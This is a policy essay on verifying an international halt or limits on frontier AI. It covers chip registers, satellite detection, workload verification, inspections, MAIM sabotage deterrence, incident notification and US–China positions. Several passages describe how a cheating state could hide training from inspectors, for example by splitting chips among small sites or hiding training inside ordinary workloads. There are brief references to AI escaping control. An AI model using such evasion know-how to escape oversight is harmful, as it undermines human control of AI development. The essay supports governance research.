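Most AI chips depend on a handful of companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. It would need new laws and a lot of paperwork, but no new technology.

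Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors confirmed its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

A register works well for detecting new chips that go missing, but much less well for finding chips that have already been smuggled. Scher and his co-authors estimate that smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. China is also developing its own chip supply chain, which outsiders could track only with China's cooperation. The register would also show who was buying chips and how many, information that companies and armed forces might want to keep secret.

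An inspector's computer could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply from a chip 1,000 kilometres further away than its owner claimed would arrive at least ten milliseconds late, because the signal has to cover the extra distance both ways. The owner cannot make the signal travel faster. But most chips now in use would need a software update for this, and an owner with something to hide could refuse to install it.

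### Finding large data centres

Satellites can pick out a big data centre by its size, its electrical substations and the heat it gives off. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100 chips draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and his co-authors think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

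Small sites are hard to find because so many other buildings resemble them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses also use a steady supply of electricity, so a small cluster's power use does not distinguish it from them. The authority would also need electricity companies to share their data, and a cheating government could tell them not to.

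*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that the constant repairs needed during big training runs would be extremely difficult under the sea. A government that wanted to hide a large site would therefore probably do best with an ordinary-looking industrial building.

Searching from the outside exposes few secrets. It works now for the largest sites, but it cannot show what their chips are doing.

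### Checking what the chips are used for

A data centre could legally run an existing chatbot under MIRI's draft but not train a much larger one, so inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart. The most detailed study of how to do this is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews. They describe three technical approaches:

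- Security features inside the chips could record what they do. This would give the clearest view, but insecure chips might need replacing, and each side would have to trust whoever made the new ones.
- Devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors could compare it with what the operator had declared.
- Sensors could measure electricity use. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on trusted computers, then check that all the declared work added up to what the sensors showed.

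Any of these could expose model weights, training data and code, an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore want automatic systems to do the checking without showing people the material. They found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheats could get around all three approaches until engineers have made substantial progress. MIRI's draft cites an estimate of two to five years for chip features that could withstand a capable government.

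Work on sensors is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in one Nvidia H200 chip. The accompanying recordings include training hidden within the ordinary running of a model, the kind of cheating inspectors would most need to catch. Monitoring 100,000 chips in a data centre whose owner was trying to defeat the sensors would be much harder.

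Inspectors could use cruder methods in the meantime. Chips usually have to exchange data far faster to train a model than to run one, so connecting them with slow cables would make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, MIRI's draft would require the owner to switch them off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

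Even perfect detection of training would miss harmful uses of existing models. Scher and his co-authors judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That judgement is less certain now that AI does so much of Anthropic's research and development. If a halt began today, inspectors would need to know whether permitted models were helping to design prohibited ones, which Scher and his co-authors accept is much harder to check than training.

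### Inspections

An inspector who walks into a large data centre can see immediately what it is. Inspections need no new technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades. Inspections work best for confirming a suspicion, because inspectors cannot search every warehouse in a country.

MIRI's draft provides for permanent monitoring at declared sites and for "challenge inspections" of suspicious ones. A country would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search anyone who left. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

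The United States and China could each block a challenge inspection on their own territory, which is a serious gap in these rules. The agreement's Executive Council would have to approve every such inspection by consensus, and those two countries would be its only initial members. The inspected country would also have a say in who the inspectors were. As written, challenge inspections would work well against a small country but might be useless against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. The drafters could fix this by denying the suspected country a vote, though the United States and China might then refuse to sign.

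Companies may also resist inspections. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. He suggests that inspectors look only at the largest clusters, and perhaps check only whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring devices on randomly chosen chips.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

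People can reveal a project that satellites miss. Along with their three technical approaches, Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work by governments. These could start with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because a secret project might employ only a few loyal people who lie convincingly.

MIRI's draft would give whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. It also relies on people to detect forbidden research, since a new training method may leave no physical trace. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are commonly thought to be essential. Officials could interview many of these people and track where they worked, but would be much less likely to notice a few researchers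 trying a completely different kind of AI on ordinary computers.

Governments might hesitate to share intelligence with the authority, because doing so could reveal how they collected it. The authority would also pass everything it received to the United States and China, so a third country that reported a suspicion about either one would be alerting the country it suspected.

### A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips

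Suppose a government hides 1,000 H100s in a warehouse. With efficient software, each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, so the cluster does about 10¹⁸. A training run at MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ calculations would take just under 12 days. The chips would use about 0.7 megawatts, a level at which power use reveals little.

In the appendix to MIRI's draft treaty, the deadline for registering a cluster is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, more than 100 by day 100, and more than 16 within two years. The treaty text itself gives governments only 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, which looks unrealistic when the appendix allows two years.

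Better algorithms make the inspectors' job harder every year. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three a year. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take, if that trend continued, to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ calculations today.

| Years of further progress | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
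|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 4 days | 39 days | 8 months |
| 2 | 31 hours | 13 days | 81 days |
| 3 | 10 hours | 4 days | 27 days |

Finishing such a run would not in itself be a disaster, because Scher and his co-authors set the limit below the level they believe is dangerous. If danger begins at 10²⁶ calculations, the hidden cluster would need more than three years to get there with today's methods, which would give spies and whistleblowers plenty of time to find it. After three years of improvement in methods at the same rate, it would need only 43 days.

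Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A similar invention could make a treaty's limits far too high before inspectors knew about it.

This is why MIRI's draft bans research into more efficient training as well as large training runs. Without the research ban, the authority would have to keep lowering its limit on private chips to offer the same protection. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to need monitoring, which Scher and his co-authors do not want.

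The research ban also covers methods for training one model across many distant sites. A government could split its 1,000 chips among 63 buildings, each holding no more than the 16 chips that the draft lets people keep without inspection. Linking them would be illegal, but inspectors would not visit those buildings. Slow connections currently make this kind of training difficult.

Baker and colleagues considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so none of the technical methods in their study would necessarily catch these small runs. Their results therefore support limits on frontier training much better than they support a limit of 16 chips.

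### Trade, sanctions and force

If inspectors found a violation, the other members would have to respond. Refusing to sell chips to the violator is the least dangerous penalty, but it works slowly. A country that already had enough chips could finish its training run, and would fall behind only as those chips became outdated. Belfield's agreement is therefore more useful for persuading countries to join than for stopping a project close to success.

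MIRI's draft has a faster procedure, which would give an accused country five days to explain itself. The council could then demand tighter monitoring, confiscate hardware or call for sanctions. But findings against a country would also need consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The draft would let any member use sabotage, seizure or military strikes as a last resort against a project trying to build superintelligence, without the council's prior approval. The attacker would have to explain its actions publicly, keep the attack limited and stop once the danger was over. It could not take territory, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and his co-authors point to earlier attacks on nuclear programmes, including the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian equipment in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran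 in June 2025.

Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China have them, and nobody could count on either government to honour a promise not to respond to an attack on its data centres. A false alarm could also be disastrous, because a member could strike on evidence that other countries had not checked.

Members would still need some way to deal with smaller countries. Scher and his co-authors think that if the United States and China stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

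### If a great power leaves

Under MIRI's draft, a country could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. Other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

A small country might accept these terms, but the United States or China could leave and keep everything it has. With 100,000 H100s, a government could complete a training run of 10²⁷ calculations in about four months, before sanctions had much effect. The other power would probably restart its own programme, and the race would resume with less trust than before.

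Scher and his co-authors mention several ways to make leaving harder. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or put important data centres in third countries. But a government could tamper with the switches and licences, as it could with the kill switches in "Intelsat for AGI", and a host country might give in to pressure from a superpower. Destroying the chips and the factories would be more reliable, because rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of the AI it already has.

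### Would the authority be too powerful?

An authority that could stop AI development everywhere would be powerful even if it never built a model. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper restraint could centralise information and power. They recommend monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any use of a monitoring device that can also switch chips off.

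Scher and his co-authors answer that the alternative is worse. They expect that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. This argument is strong for readers who think such a system is coming soon, but weaker for those who expect slower progress or expect several developers to succeed at about the same time. The argument also depends on somebody solving alignment, which the same paper says developers are not on track to do.

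The draft treaty gives two governments much power over everyone else. The United States and China could amend it without any other member's consent. They would appoint the head of the inspectorate and pay for it, and might be able to disable chips in other countries remotely. Every training run above 10²² calculations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese on-site inspector. Sixteen H100s can do that many calculations in about a week, so a Brazilian university could need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a modest research project.

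The two great powers could restrain each other, because each would have a veto. Those vetoes would not help Brazil if the two powers agreed to keep useful technology for themselves. The council could admit more members, and the treaty could require some of the new members to approve amendments. But Scher and his co-authors kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly, which is an advantage when one discovery can make a limit obsolete.

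Governments could also misuse the system at home. A list of AI researchers, with regular interviews and checks on their jobs, would be useful to a regime that wanted to silence them. Interviewers might use better lie detectors, which Baker and colleagues say are open to abuse.

Still, the authority would be less dangerous than a joint project that had built superintelligence. It would depend on its members for money, intelligence and soldiers, and either great power could bring it down by leaving. Devices that made leaving impossible would remove that protection, so governments that wanted to keep the power to end the authority would have to accept some risk that the halt would collapse.

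## Can several countries develop advanced AI side by side without disaster?

Several countries already develop advanced AI in parallel, and they will probably continue unless governments create a joint project or agree to a halt. The outcome depends on how they treat one another. In an unrestrained rivalry, each government builds what it can and relies on its own defences. In a world of two blocs, the United States and China each supply AI to their allies, and most other countries have to choose a supplier. Rivals could also keep competing but accept a few common rules, such as a duty to warn one another about accidents. Two blocs could adopt such rules at least as easily as ten separate countries.

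Parallel development appeals to people who don't want to trust any government or board with supreme power. It also lets people compare the results of separate efforts. If an American and a Chinese system assessed the same drug and disagreed, doctors would know that at least one was wrong, although a flaw that both shared would go unnoticed. Parallel development needs no founding treaty, so failed negotiations cannot prevent it. But rivals may cut corners, fight or let dangerous tools escape. One of them may still pull far enough ahead to dominate the rest, and the best-known plan for preventing this relies on threats.

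### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), calls this plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They took the name from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It has five steps:

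1. A country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the AI peacefully.
2. The likeliest way to get there is to let AI systems do AI research without people. This could turn a small lead into a huge one, or lead to a loss of control. Both would threaten every other country.
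3. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop such a project before it succeeds.
4. They are able to do so. The data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.
5. Each government expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, so none makes one.

The threats would follow an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. A government could back down at any step. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

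Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why that would not work in a race to AGI. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, costs I to mount, and brings damage D on the attacker if it fails. The attacker gains on average only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

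If I is 1, D is 100 and the strike has a 50% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 102. At a 1% chance, it must be worth more than 10,000. Well-hidden weapons therefore make it safe for both sides to wait. The winner of a race to AGI would be too strong to punish if it controlled its AI, and would ruin everybody anyway if it lost control.

MAIM avoids this difficulty because rivals would act before the project finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want it to last for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify. But the threat is useful only before superintelligence exists, so rivals would have to notice the project, judge it unacceptable and damage it badly enough in time.

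### Would rivals notice in time?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) checks the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds its red lines the biggest weakness. Hendrycks has suggested drawing one red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Some people think an intelligence explosion could follow too quickly for a rival to respond. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. For example, AI already does a growing share of Anthropic's research, and it is hard to say when a rival should object.

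A line drawn earlier would be hard to apply. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and they keep finding ways to improve models after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold also argues, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes.

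Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish what it needs inspections to detect. It could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

AI researchers also disagree about whether red lines would work. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a ban on AI writing code that nobody reviews would be fairly clear, but it would also prohibit much harmless work. A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most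 trustworthy".

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without one. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" alone would be too vague a threshold, but they think governments could make the lines clearer by talking. They also say that most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

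The cyberattack example is less reassuring than it seems, because a government that shuts down another country's power grid knows it is attacking. A company that trains a better programming model is carrying on its usual work, and might cross a rival's vaguely drawn line without realising it was there.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

Sabotage may only delay a project. Engineers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice if someone corrupted it, and they could go back to the last good copy. Viruses that destroy equipment have also done limited damage. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. A similar attack on AI chips would have to reach many sites with different equipment, and operators could switch off the power once they detected it. In war games about superintelligence, the American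 and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides have kept going at a slower pace.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have rarely had a large effect, even in wars between countries that are good at them. A well-funded project could also use its own AI to find and repair flaws. Better algorithms would make a later attempt to build advanced AI harder to find.

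A government that expects to lose its project to sabotage may also have little reason to stop voluntarily. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that stopping costs about as much as being sabotaged, since the government loses the programme in both cases. A simple calculation shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose a project costs C, success is worth V, and sabotage ends the project for good with probability q. The government gains on average from trying unless q is more than

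1 − C/V.

If the rival's response also does damage D when the sabotage succeeds, for example by spreading to other industries, q only needs to exceed (V − C)/(V + D). The table uses both formulas and sets D equal to V in the last column.

| Value of success | Chance of success that sabotage alone needs | Chance needed if the response also does damage as large as the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the cost | 80% | 40% |
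| 20 times the cost | 95% | 48% |
| 100 times the cost | 99% | 50% |

If superintelligence would bring world domination, the bottom row is the most realistic, and sabotage alone would deter a government only if it were almost certain to work. Leaders who dislike risk might be easier to deter than these figures suggest, though those who fear that a rival will build it first might be harder. MIRI therefore expects governments to resort to punishment, which is more likely than sabotage to start a war.

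Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to continue. That government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. It might avoid the riskiest methods if those were most likely to bring an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, everyone else would know its intentions. This is plausible, but the original argument promised that MAIM would prevent a bid for dominance, and slowing one is a much weaker result.

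### Could rivals limit the fighting?

If better security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, only the most extreme forms of escalation would be left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that risks nuclear war by firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training the world's most advanced AI there. Deterrence also requires every important leader to know about the threat and believe it. A leader who thought superintelligence was science fiction might cross a red line without expecting any response.

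The plan's supporters are less worried about ignorance. They note that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies and that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on data centres. Public attitudes can also change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. Governments with poor information might attack early whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM. A country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They argue that known steps and regular talks would make such attacks less likely. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a country seeking total power.

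Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects, are right that a race could lead to war without it. But that doesn't show that MAIM would reduce the risk. If governments came to accept attacks on data centres as legitimate, one of them could use a weak suspicion as an excuse to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot tell whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They are also unsure how deterrence would affect alignment, because it would give researchers more time but also encourage governments to build AI that seeks power over their enemies.

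The deterrence argument, as summarised in Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is partly a prediction that countries will use force to prevent a rival from racing to superintelligence. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, no such threats or sabotage have appeared yet. Covert sabotage might be happening without the public knowing, or leaders might think superintelligence is still far away. In either case, there is no public evidence yet that this kind of deterrence works.

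MIRI proposes drawing the red lines much earlier, around chip factories or large data centres, roughly as its draft treaty does. Countries would then give up developing more advanced AI, along with some of its benefits.

### Security that doesn't rely on attack

Threats can also protect AI projects. Hatz reports that Seth Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. A government might try to combine the two ideas by protecting ordinary data centres but allowing attacks on attempts to build superintelligence. It would then need a reliable way to tell them apart, which is the same problem as setting red lines.

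Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's most advanced projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Tighter security against terrorists and thieves could also keep out a foreign government's saboteurs, and that government might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

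*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a selfish reason to be careful. It describes AI competition as partly a marathon in which a country's score is its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If one country gained 100 and lost 40 to accidents, it would finish behind a slower one that gained 80 and lost 10. Governments could act on this reasoning without an agreement with a rival, but it is persuasive only if the contest is long. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest would care much less about its score in later years.

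### Rules that rivals could share

Some rules are useful even between governments that distrust each other. Verification matters most when one side could gain by secretly breaking a rule and the other would suffer.

| Measure | What each government would do | Does it depend on verification? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Warn the others if an AI system escapes control or causes serious harm abroad | No, although nobody can be sure that a silent government has nothing to report |
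| Shared safety research | Publish or exchange methods for aligning AI and preventing misuse | No, because the recipients can test the methods themselves |
| Common testing | Use the same tests for dangerous abilities | Partly, because a government could leave out a secret model or submit a different one |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Promise that a person will make every decision to launch | Not to make the promise, but relying on it would require checks that are very hard to carry out |
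| Limits on the AI itself | Stay below an agreed size or ability | Yes |

Notification is probably the easiest place to start, and the United States and China have announced a channel for it. Notification would be most valuable if an AI's mistake looked like an attack. Suppose a country's autonomous drone misread an unfamiliar situation and fired on a foreign ship. The other government might have minutes to decide whether somebody had ordered the shot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that governments should agree on how to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons. It notes that AI models can become less reliable when conditions differ from their training, and that such failures are hard to explain or repair. In a crisis, even an honest government might not know at first why its weapon had fired.

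Shared tests would work without inspectors for models that companies already sell, because a foreign laboratory could buy access and repeat the tests. They would miss models that a company or an army kept to itself. Governments could still use the tests to learn which abilities to worry about and to agree on which results are dangerous.

Several countries have promised that people will control nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. Compliance would be extremely hard to verify, because no government wants foreigners examining the software that controls its nuclear weapons. Yet each government has its own reasons to keep people in control, since an enemy might trick an AI, or the AI might miss something that a person would understand. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI programmed to assume that both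 sides were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other ways rivals could cooperate, including agreeing on minimal standards for the values advanced AI should follow and researching how societies can adapt to it. They think deterrence and cooperation might help each other, because deterrence could give rivals time that they could use better by cooperating. But they warn that too much hostility would ruin the cooperation.

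Small agreements may not lead to larger ones. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, expects governments and companies to cooperate on technical standards for commercial AI while states develop military systems in secret. He bases this on a study of Russia and the European Union, which kept trading energy during serious political conflict. That trade did not change Russia's strategic aims, and much of it ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Rules on AI incidents and testing could therefore survive rivalry between states, but governments should not expect them to end it.

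### The June 2026 suspension

If several countries developed advanced AI side by side, most other countries would be their customers. In June 2026 those customers learned how quickly a supplier's government could cut them off. Anthropic released Fable 5, one of its two most advanced models, on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to keep foreigners away from its best models, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), a report from Estonia.

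According to Anthropic's public statement, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), an export control directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two products use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it had to disable both for all customers, including Americans, to comply, though its other models kept working.

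Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding flaws in software. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, called the US order limiting foreign access a misunderstanding, and said it was trying to restore access. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that American export controls had for years focused on chips and the tools that power AI. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the order as a reversal of policy.

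The order applied to allies as well as rivals. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said it had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. He pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. But British chips alone would not have helped, because a British data centre that ran Fable 5 under licence would also have had to switch it off. A data centre that ran a downloaded open-weight model could have carried on.

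The episode is limited evidence of how the United States would generally treat its allies. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government because it had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Shutting the models down also hurt American customers, which gives Washington a reason not to do it often. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the most recent improvements, but losing those could matter much more during an intelligence explosion.

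### What middle powers can do

A middle power that wants more independence can build a national model, join a shared project or use its position in the chip supply chain. It can build a national model without competing at the frontier. Two Swiss universities, for example, released an open model called Apertus in 2025. Any government can also adapt an open-weight model made elsewhere. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones and are good enough for most public services. A developer that stops publishing new versions cannot take back copies already downloaded.

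This approach is good insurance against a sudden loss of access, but it would not give a country much influence over superintelligence. Belfield estimates that within a decade, a frontier training run will cost at least several times Britain's investment in chips. Most countries would also still import their chips, although ordinary chips they already have would keep working under export controls.

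Several countries could share the cost of developing advanced AI, as in MacAskill's "Airbus for AGI". France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970, and Spain and Britain later joined. Airbus eventually broke American dominance of large airliners, but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. It had time to catch up because airliners stay competitive for decades, whereas an AI model can fall behind in months.

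Airbus also divided the work between its members, and Britain made the wings. Large training runs are harder to divide, so one member would probably host the main data centre and could seize the AI. A shared project would also add another competitor to the race. It might be most useful as a threat, if the prospect of it persuaded the United States to guarantee its allies access.

Only a few countries, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, have leverage over the chip supply. In return for continued chip supplies, they could ask for something stronger than a promise, such as an encrypted copy of the AI model's weights in a data centre on their own territory, with the right to use it if the AI supplier cut them off.

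The leverage works in both directions. The Dutch chip-making machines contain American parts, so Washington also has a say in who can buy them. Taiwan depends on American support against China, so it would find it very hard to refuse the United States. China has less to lose from a new ban, since it already cannot buy the most advanced machines.

Middle powers in the supply chain could also take part in deterrence without attacking anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja list the chip supply as one weak point of a bid for superintelligence, and estimate that powerful states could block it for months or years. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea jointly stopped supplying a country making such a bid, they would risk economic retaliation but probably not a nuclear war. They would have to act before the project had enough chips to finish.

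## Which arrangements would governments accept?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has agreed to admit inspectors, limit what its companies build or develop AI jointly. Twenty other countries have asked for stronger international oversight, but none is home to a leading frontier developer.

The arrangements a government could accept range roughly from talking about risks to notifying others of incidents, adopting common standards, accepting inspection and, at the far end, developing AI jointly. Each step usually requires governments to give up more secrecy or freedom of action. It also matters whether a leader has talked about an arrangement, signed it or acted on it, because a remark to reporters is much easier to drop than a law.

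### The United States

President Trump has both rejected global rules on AI and asked for some. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. In November 2026, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to watch it. His administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or "SI", so its statements about SI cover today's models as well as superintelligence in the usual sense.

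Trump objects to rules mainly because they could make the United States lose its lead. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails for that reason, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November he announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change, but notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said, "whoever wins SI wins".

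He had also told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). A requirement to test models before release might meet that condition, but a halt to frontier training almost certainly would not.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, has been more consistent. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, evidence that AI is dangerous is a reason to develop it faster.

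The White House has obtained one signed agreement on AI safety, with companies rather than other governments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). No court can enforce it. The accord suggests that the administration will accept common standards that American companies apply to themselves.

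Most of the administration's actions are meant to preserve the American lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

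Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. This policy would conflict with MacAskill's plan to put half of the computing power of "Intelsat for AGI" outside the United States. An ally that wanted a copy of an American model on its own territory would also have to build the data centre without an American company.

### China

Chinese leaders speak more warmly about global governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. At the Shenzhen meeting Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

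玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, is more specific. It draws partly on a person involved in the Chinese side of the talks and sets out three aims:

- The two countries should agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control.
- They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report.
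- They should bring AI governance into a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

The demand for consequences goes further than anything Bessent has described in public. But it was made in a commentary rather than as a negotiating position, and China would have to accept the same consequences.

China has its own reasons for wanting more countries involved. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Countries that rely on free Chinese models might side with China in a large organisation, where the United States would have less influence than in a small group of allies. China would also find it far easier to host such an organisation than to open its data centres to foreign inspectors.

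China has not agreed with the United States to anything that would slow Chinese companies down. Bessent says China has ordered few H200 chips because it is trying to build its own chip industry, and he thinks China is probably many years behind. He negotiates for the United States and has a reason to present its position as strong. But if he is right about the orders, American chips may already be losing their value as a bargaining tool.

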